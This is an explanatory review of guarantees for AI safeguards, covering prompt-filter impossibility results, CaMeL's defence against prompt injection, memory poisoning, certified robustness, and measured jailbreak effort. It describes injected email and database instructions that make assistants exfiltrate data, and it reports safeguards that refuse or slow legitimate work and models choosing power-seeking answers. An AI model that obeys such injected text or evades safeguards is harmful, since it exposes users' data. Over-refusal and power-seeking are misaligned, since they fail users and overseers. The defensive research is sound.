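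Checking the model's answers instead of its prompts doesn't always help. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second one whose outputs count as harmful but which no efficient filter can tell apart from the original's. The harm depends on the solution to a puzzle that would take exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run. This could describe a business plan whose bad effects appear only after someone carries it out, but it doesn't fit weapon instructions well, because they are useful only if a person can read and follow them.

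### Fixed rules

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argues more broadly, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompts will break the policy without being caught. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In that version, no program that checks proofs can confirm every true statement of the form "every program that outputs this text is longer than *n*".

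Vassilev applies Chaitin's theorem to the texts of forbidden prompts and concludes that some of them evade every policy. This doesn't follow, because a guardrail doesn't need to compute the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. Suppose a policy forbids all prompts that contain the word "bomb". A simple search for the word enforces this policy perfectly, even though Chaitin's theorem applies to those prompts.

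Vassilev's practical argument is stronger. Policies usually concern what a prompt means, and there are endless ways to express or disguise a meaning. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep looking for new attacks and updating their rules. Following this advice produces the repaired defences discussed earlier.

A similar theorem holds for AI agents that write programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads each program and decides whether to let it run. Suppose the only requirement is that a program must never delete a certain file. The gatekeeper can run each program in isolation and eventually catch any that deletes the file. But no finite set of checkable rules approves all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones.

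A program could run some other computation and delete the file if that computation ever finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. Rules that approved every safe program and no unsafe one would therefore identify every computation that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed to be impossible. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and delete the file if it finds one. To approve that program, the gatekeeper would need a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

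The gatekeeper can avoid the theorem's limits by rejecting some safe programs. For example, it could approve only programs that contain no delete instruction. It can also require a visible action, such as writing a log entry before changing anything, because a finite record is enough to confirm that the program did so.

A time limit also lets the gatekeeper answer the question by running the program in isolation for the full time. No checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that answers before time runs out is wrong about that program.

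Such programs are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one whose behaviour could be established.

### Finding a leak and ruling one out

A limit on prompt length makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a defender could in principle test them all. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study how hard it is to do better than this exhaustive testing. They fix the maximum prompt length, the way the model chooses its output, and an efficient test for whether an output reveals protected information.

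If someone supplies a prompt that causes a leak, anyone can check it by running the model once, but deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. Every leak-free system can therefore have a short, quickly checkable proof that it is leak-free only if NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

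Random outputs make certification harder still if the defender tolerates some probability of a leak, such as 1%. One leaking output no longer proves that a prompt exceeds the limit. An exact check has to count how many of the possible random draws lead to a leak, and certification has to do this for every prompt. But sampling is enough to check a suspicious prompt whose leak probability is clearly above or below the limit.

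These results describe the worst case over all models, and some restricted designs are much easier to certify. Feng and Stiller give a polynomial-time method for a simple kind of transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each part of their network can use only a short stretch of the prompt until a single final attention step combines everything. With two attention steps that span the whole prompt, certification can be co-NP-complete. Modern language models have many such steps, though a particular model might still have structure that makes it easier to certify.

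Feng and Stiller also trained models on planted secrets and tested every prompt in a set of 4,096. Thirty pairs of secret and model leaked on at least one prompt. A random test of 256 prompts would on average have missed every leak in 41% of these pairs.

The result depends on how many prompts leak:

| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Chance that 256 random tests miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
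| 10 | 52% |
| 50 | 4% |

Even a complete test guarantees results only for the settings used in the test. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in batches instead of one at a time, the verdict changed for one of 48 combinations. Small differences in the order of calculations can change a model's output, so a defender should test the system with the settings that will be used in practice.

### Counting planted notes

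Some assistants save notes from past conversations and look up relevant ones to answer later questions. An attacker can mislead other users by planting a false note, an attack called memory poisoning. Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that no filter can guarantee protection by checking only each note's content, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant note that contains a false claim.

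The theorem is wrong as worded, because a filter that rejects every note is perfectly safe. It also doesn't rule out a filter that accepts only notes from a fixed list. The argument works for filters that accept any plausible note on the right topic and can't otherwise check whether it is true.

Sharma's defence therefore checks where each note came from. The system uses a secret key to sign notes that arrive through the normal route, and ignores notes without a valid signature. In tests on 15 questions about company policy, this cut the success rate of notes inserted directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. The defence doesn't stop a legitimate user from planting a false note, because the system signs that note too.

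Against such users, the defence limits how much a few notes can affect the answer. The system retrieves the 20 most relevant notes, picks five at random and answers from those. It does this five times and takes a vote. If *t* of the 20 notes are false, the chance that a given draw includes at least one of them is

$$c = 1 - \binom{20-t}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5}$$

The proof assumes the worst, which is that any draw with a false note gives the attacker's answer. The attacker then wins a majority with a probability of at most

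$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}c^i(1-c)^{5-i}$$

With one false note, *c* is 25% and the bound is 10.4%. The bound rises to 40.2% with two false notes and 68.4% with three. The attacker can write anything in each note, but the guarantee still depends on a budget for the number of notes. Limiting how much each user can write helps enforce that budget, unless the attacker can open more accounts.

The procedure Sharma tested doesn't quite match the proof. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins, even without a majority. If two answers are malicious, two are correct and one is neither, the attacker's answer ties with the correct one. If the attacker can win ties, the bound for one false note rises from 10.4% to 36.7%. Requiring three matching labels would fix this. The vote also depends on the judge, and a judge that could reliably recognise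 malicious answers could discard them without a vote.

In 450 trials with one false note among the 20, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time against Sharma's method. It succeeded 3.8% of the time against a defence without a guarantee, which compares the model's answer with the one it would give without any notes. Sharma's method needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it reduced the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%.

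### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The surest way to stop a model from revealing a secret is never to give it the secret. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) argues that hiding training data from a model's users conflicts with making the model useful. It recommends keeping private data out of training, or limiting access to the trained model to people allowed to see the data. Similarly, hostile text can't make a model send email if the model has no means of sending it.

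CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, builds on this idea to protect assistants from prompt injection. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Summarise Anna's latest email about the budget and send the summary to Ben." An attacker has got into Anna's account, and the email contains an instruction to send the user's bank statements to an outside address. In an ordinary assistant, the same model reads the email and chooses the next action, so it may follow the attacker's instruction.

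CaMeL splits this work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarised, and sends the result to Ben. A quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and carries out the actions.

The planning model never sees the email, so nothing in the email can change the program. Since the program has no step that opens the bank statements, the assistant won't send them, however long or clever the attacker's text is. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the assistant's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

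In the report's four-slot form, A is any text in the email, B is unlimited, D is the whole assistant, and v is zero actions outside the plan. The guarantee also assumes the interpreter has no bugs and the user is honest. CaMeL doesn't stop users who try to jailbreak the model, so the theorems about filtering user prompts still matter.

#### Tracking where data came from

A fixed plan isn't always enough. If the user says, "Send the budget file to the address in Anna's email," the plan takes the address from the email, where the attacker can put their own.

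To deal with this, CaMeL attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for where it came from and one for who may read it. Anything computed from labelled data, including the quarantined model's output, inherits the labels. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If only the user and two colleagues may read the budget file, the policy can block sending it to anyone else. This approach, called information-flow control, is much older than language models.

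The check also blocks the request when Anna really does want the file to go to someone new. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without any attacks on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools such as email and banking. With the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 tasks. Security rules blocked at least 17 others, and in 22 the plan failed to do what the user wanted. *CaMeLoT* includes no run of the same model without CaMeL, so it is unclear how many of those 22 tasks the model would have completed alone.

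*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's results on AgentDojo more favourably, with task performance comparable to other systems' and nearly all the attacks stopped. The loss in performance probably depends on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models with a version of CaMeL for groups of agents and found that stronger models tended to lose less.

#### What the email can still change

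The attacker can still control what the summary says. If the email gives a false budget figure, Ben receives it in a message from the user's own account and may act on it. The attacker can also use the email to influence any choice the plan leaves open. If the plan is to accept a meeting only when the email calls it urgent, the attacker decides whether the assistant accepts.

The guarantee is also only as good as the security policy. CaMeL's policies look at one action at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer" or "close every incident you open". CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the entire plan against such rules before running it. In a test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues designed most of these plans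 to break rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often that would matter.

CaMeLoT can check plans in advance despite Pérez-Acle's theorem for two reasons. CaMeL's planning model writes in a restricted form of Python without arbitrary loops, and CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan. It can't check facts that are known only when the plan runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file. It reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies in full and left the rest wholly or partly to CaMeL's own checks.

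Information can also escape through side channels, which are effects that the labels don't record. Suppose a plan visits a public website only if a private email mentions a merger. The visit sends no private text, but the website's owner may still learn something from it. An assistant's response time can also reveal a secret. Pérez-Acle's definition of confidentiality ignores timing, so a program could satisfy it and still leak information this way.

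#### When one assistant instructs another

Many systems divide a task among several AI agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

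The coordinating agent treated the summary as untrusted data, as CaMeL requires, but included it in a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the attacker's text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The system as a whole therefore departed from its plan even though each agent followed its own.

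Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a remedy, multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. Only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planning model. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates are close because few of the benchmark's attacks got through the gap between agents, but an attacker who knows about that gap can target it every time.

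## How the guarantees fare in deployed systems

Hardly any deployed AI system has a worst-case guarantee. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that research on certificates is still at a low level of technical readiness. The commercial safeguards discussed below have been tested but have no proofs of robustness. Attacks on them still show how well the assumptions behind certificates hold in practice.

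### Attacked inputs can have certificates too

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, and that the model's current label may already be wrong. Researchers often describe the radius inaccurately as the distance to the nearest successful attack.

Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a cat by a distance of 1.2, so that a classifier labels it "dog". If the classifier also labels every photograph within 0.4 of the altered one "dog", the altered photograph can have a certified radius of 0.4. A service that receives only the altered photograph can therefore certify the wrong label.

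Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label with a probability of 75%. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula certifies every input to a radius of 0.34. If there are ten equally common classes, 90% of these certified labels are wrong. Certified accuracy, the usual benchmark measure, would be low for this classifier because it counts only correct labels. But a deployed service usually can't compute certified accuracy because it doesn't know the correct labels.

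The reply is that a certificate is meant to guarantee that changes within the radius don't affect the label, not to detect attacks. The guarantee also applies in reverse, so if the attacker moved the photograph by less than 0.4, the original must also have been labelled "dog" and the attack made no difference. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label is stable if the attacker's budget is known to be within the certified radius. In the cat example, the attacker's change was three times that radius. The certificate is therefore useful only if the service has a good estimate of the budget, and it never covers mistakes that the classifier makes without an attack.

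The budget also has to be measured in a way that suits the attack. Rotating a photograph slightly can change most of its pixel values, so a certificate for small straight-line distances is unlikely to cover it. To convert a certificate for straight-line distance into one for the largest change to any single value, Cullen and colleagues divide the radius by the square root of the number of values in the image. That divisor is about 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image.

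Certificates can also help attackers, who can use a published radius to rule out smaller changes and narrow their search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access, and argue that using certificates may even make a system less secure. The bound still holds against an attacker who knows it. Knowing the radius only speeds up the search for larger changes, which the certificate never covered, and an attacker with a copy of the model could compute the radius anyway.

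More broadly, Cullen and colleagues worry that people will take "certified" to mean "secure" and neglect other precautions. They support this prediction about people's behavior mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising. The concern is a good reason to state the attacker's budget next to every certificate, but not to stop computing certificates.

### Attackers who study the defence

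Tests, unlike proofs, can miss attacks designed for a specific defence. In October 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences for language models and overcame most of them, although almost no successful attacks had originally been reported for the majority.

Commercial developers keep part of their defences secret. Anthropic, for example, blocks harmful requests and answers with Constitutional Classifiers, which are models trained on examples generated from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method but omits some details for security. Attackers may therefore know less than the proofs assume, and without a proof, nobody can say how much of the measured robustness would remain if those details leaked.

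Tests can also give attackers information they wouldn't have in practice. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that someone who intended harm could check an answer only by following its instructions, which is far harder and slower.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

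For language models, the closest thing to a measured attack budget is the time people need to find a universal jailbreak. The most recent figure, from May 2026, comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reports that a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four versions of Anthropic's classifiers by paying people to attack them. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight target questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give:

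| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The gain in robustness is less certain than the fall in running cost, which is large and easy to verify. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of producing one or none. The target questions and the payment scheme also changed between some of the tests.

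Even at a low refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handles 100 million exchanges a day would refuse 50,000 of them, some correctly.

Participants together spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production version over the whole test, and the person who found its one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours. Participants averaged 114 attempts an hour, which suggests that they automated many of them. As automation improves, a person can make more attempts in an hour, so hours are an unstable unit for an attacker's budget.

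A bounty may also fail to attract the strongest attackers. No paid participant found a jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in the required detail. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Getting one model to answer requests about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes, while another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

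The seven-hour figure comes from one of the best-defended areas of one of the best-defended models. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute attributes such differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences, and found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. A budget estimated for one model or topic may therefore be badly wrong for another.

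In February 2025, 339 people took part in Anthropic's seven-day public test, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four of them passed all eight levels, none before the sixth day. One used a clearly universal jailbreak, and another used one that was borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours.

The test would have had no successes if it had ended after five days. An earlier private test did end with none. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None found a universal jailbreak in the classifiers, although one report looked like a success until Anthropic traced it to a fault in the surrounding software. Even if participants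 found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, there would be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

The private test used a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of compute to run. An improved version added 23.7% to the model's compute use and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that rise in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance.

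When people can share a jailbreak, the relevant budget is the combined effort of everyone looking for one. If one in 10,000 users of a service with 100 million users spent an hour looking, they would spend 10,000 hours in total, nearly three times the effort in Anthropic's public test. CaMeL's guarantee about an assistant's actions doesn't require an estimate of this effort, because it holds whatever text an attacker writes.

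These tests also measure only what the graders count as success. Anthropic's grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. This error is small, but the grader compared answers with those of an unprotected model and did not measure harm. The UK AI Security Institute likewise warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

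### Turning hours into a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could use such measurements to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk in a particular setting is below a stated level. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who want to cause large-scale harm.

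Experts write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need answered. A red team, paid to attack the system, then tries to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how many hours they spend. If a real user would have lost an account during the attack, the developer adds the time needed to open a new account, which a separate test measures.

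The next step compares this delay with the time that novices are willing to spend. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time people will spend, *a* the number of attempts a year and *D* the damage from each success. The expected damage per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates this for people with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. The model assumes that people with the protected assistant make the same requests in the same order as people with the unprotected one, but take longer to reach the same probability of success because they also have to evade the safeguards.

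Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and half the people give up after 10 weeks and half after 30. Let each week's worth of requests take two further weeks of evading safeguards, so that everything takes three times as long. With made-up success rates:

| | Success within 10 weeks | Success within 30 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.10 |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 6% | 0.40 |
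| Protected assistant | 0.67% | 2% | 0.13 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.3 successes a year, or one every 3.3 years. The protected one adds 0.033, or one every 30 years. The developer releases the model only if the added damage is below a threshold chosen in advance.

The model is less reliable at extreme values. If evasion took four weeks for each week of requests, the model would predict fewer successes with the protected assistant than with no assistant, even though anyone can stop using an assistant that slows them down.

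If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test, and then works for every request, the safeguards provide almost no protection in this model. Ten weeks of full-time work is 400 hours, so spending seven of them on finding the jailbreak lowers the chance of success in that time only from 2% to 1.97%. The safeguards would protect more if novices needed far longer than experts to find a jailbreak, or if the developer blocked the jailbreak or the novices' accounts before they could finish.

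A safety case of this kind isn't a worst-case guarantee. When a red team succeeds after 30 hours, this proves that evasion takes *at most* 30 hours for people with its skills, but the safety case has to show that attackers must spend *at least* a certain time. Clymer and colleagues therefore assume that the red team is more capable than the average novice, has at least the same resources and has good incentives to succeed. Someone outside the team may still find a quicker method. Much of the other evidence is expert judgement, including on whether the requests are representative. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

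The calculation can still support a decision about release. If every input is a cautious estimate, the result is an upper limit on expected damage from the attackers considered. The calculation also shows which inputs matter most. In the example, a developer would learn more from measuring how quickly novices obtain a shared jailbreak than from another 1,000 hours of tests.

### Defences that change after release

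Anthropic kept its classifiers unchanged throughout the public test so that participants could search for weaknesses in one version. It says that in normal use it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and could update the classifiers if it found a weakness. The test therefore fit the assumption of a fixed defence better than normal use does.

Developers also change safeguards between releases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other safeguards add protection beyond the model's own refusals. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier tests and has a team on call at all hours to deal with new ones.

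A certificate computed for a system doesn't automatically apply after the system changes. Some guarantees take little work to update. The proof for erase-and-check holds for any filter, so a developer who replaces the filter only has to remeasure how many harmful prompts the new one detects. But a certificate based on a network's weights has to be recomputed when the weights change.

Quick changes also burden legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks unrelated to security.

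Models with openly available weights are the exception, because the developer can't repair copies that other people run. Users can also remove trained-in refusals with little effort and switch off any separate monitoring. Davies estimates that such models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Proofs about a fixed defence don't cover attackers who can dismantle it.

Developers who can still update a model have to respond to a jailbreak before the risk gets too high. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the estimated risk takes three months to exceed the threshold because the harmful projects take a long time, so a developer who repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month would be in time. This reasoning fails for harm that takes only a few requests or a few days, and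 the paper leaves such cases unresolved.

### From hundreds of queries to millions

A test may use a thousand queries, whereas a popular service answers billions a day. If 900 test queries produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about one in 300, which would still allow up to about 300 failures in 90,000 queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query. A language model chooses its output partly at random, so a query that has always produced a refusal may have a small chance of producing something harmful. For a specified harmful output, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, even if the chance is one in a billion.

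They then look at how the riskiest queries get worse as the sample grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for large *n*, where *C* and *k* are constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the logarithm by the same factor. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

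Suppose that in a test of 900 queries, the tenth-riskiest has a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ and the riskiest $10^{-6}$. These stand for the worst query in 90 and the worst in 900. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, for a tenfold increase in queries. Going from 900 to 90,000 applies that factor twice, which gives 6 × 0.75² = 3.375, or a probability of about one in 2,400:

| Number of queries | Forecast failure probability of the riskiest query |
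|---|---|
| 900 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 90,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 9 million | 1 in 79 |
| 900 million | 1 in 12 |

A model that looked almost perfectly safe in testing would probably still receive a query that often makes it fail. Even before then, small risks add up over many queries, as they do when an attacker tries repeatedly.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 90,000. In their misuse experiments, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. For the forecast of one in 2,400, that range runs from one in 24,000 to one in 240. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts in the last two rows of the table extrapolate further than their experiments, which covered at most a thousandfold increase.

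An estimate that is too low a third of the time can't serve as a worst-case guarantee. A developer could add a safety margin, but the estimate would still assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers choose their queries and change the ones that fail. An attacker who searches may find a query that works half the time long before 900 million ordinary queries have produced one that works one time in 12. Jones and colleagues state that they didn't study attackers who adapt.

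The method is better suited to failures that nobody is trying to cause. In another experiment, researchers varied the standing instructions that businesses give a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. For individual questions, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. A developer could also track the riskiest queries during deployment and investigate before any of them produces a failure.

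### What remains of each premise

| Premise | How deployment departs from it | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The defender knows the budget | Finding a universal jailbreak takes from minutes to many hours, depending on the model, the topic and the attacker. People can automate the search and share what they find. | The bound holds up to the stated budget. Whether real attackers stay within it is a separate question. |
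| The attacker knows the defence | Developers keep details secret, but attackers can learn from the system's responses. | A proof that allows full knowledge still holds. A test result applies only to the attackers who took part. |
| The defence stays fixed | Developers update hosted models, while users can alter open ones. | The proof covers the version it describes. After a change, the developer must check it again. |
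| The attacker gets one try | Services answer billions of queries, and attackers adapt after failures. | A certificate for every change within a radius holds for any number of tries. A bound on the chance of failure per try has to be multiplied by the number of tries. |
| The measured loss is the harm that matters | A certified label can be wrong, and graders measure detail or compliance instead of harm. | The label or score stays within the bound. Linking it to harm takes other evidence. |
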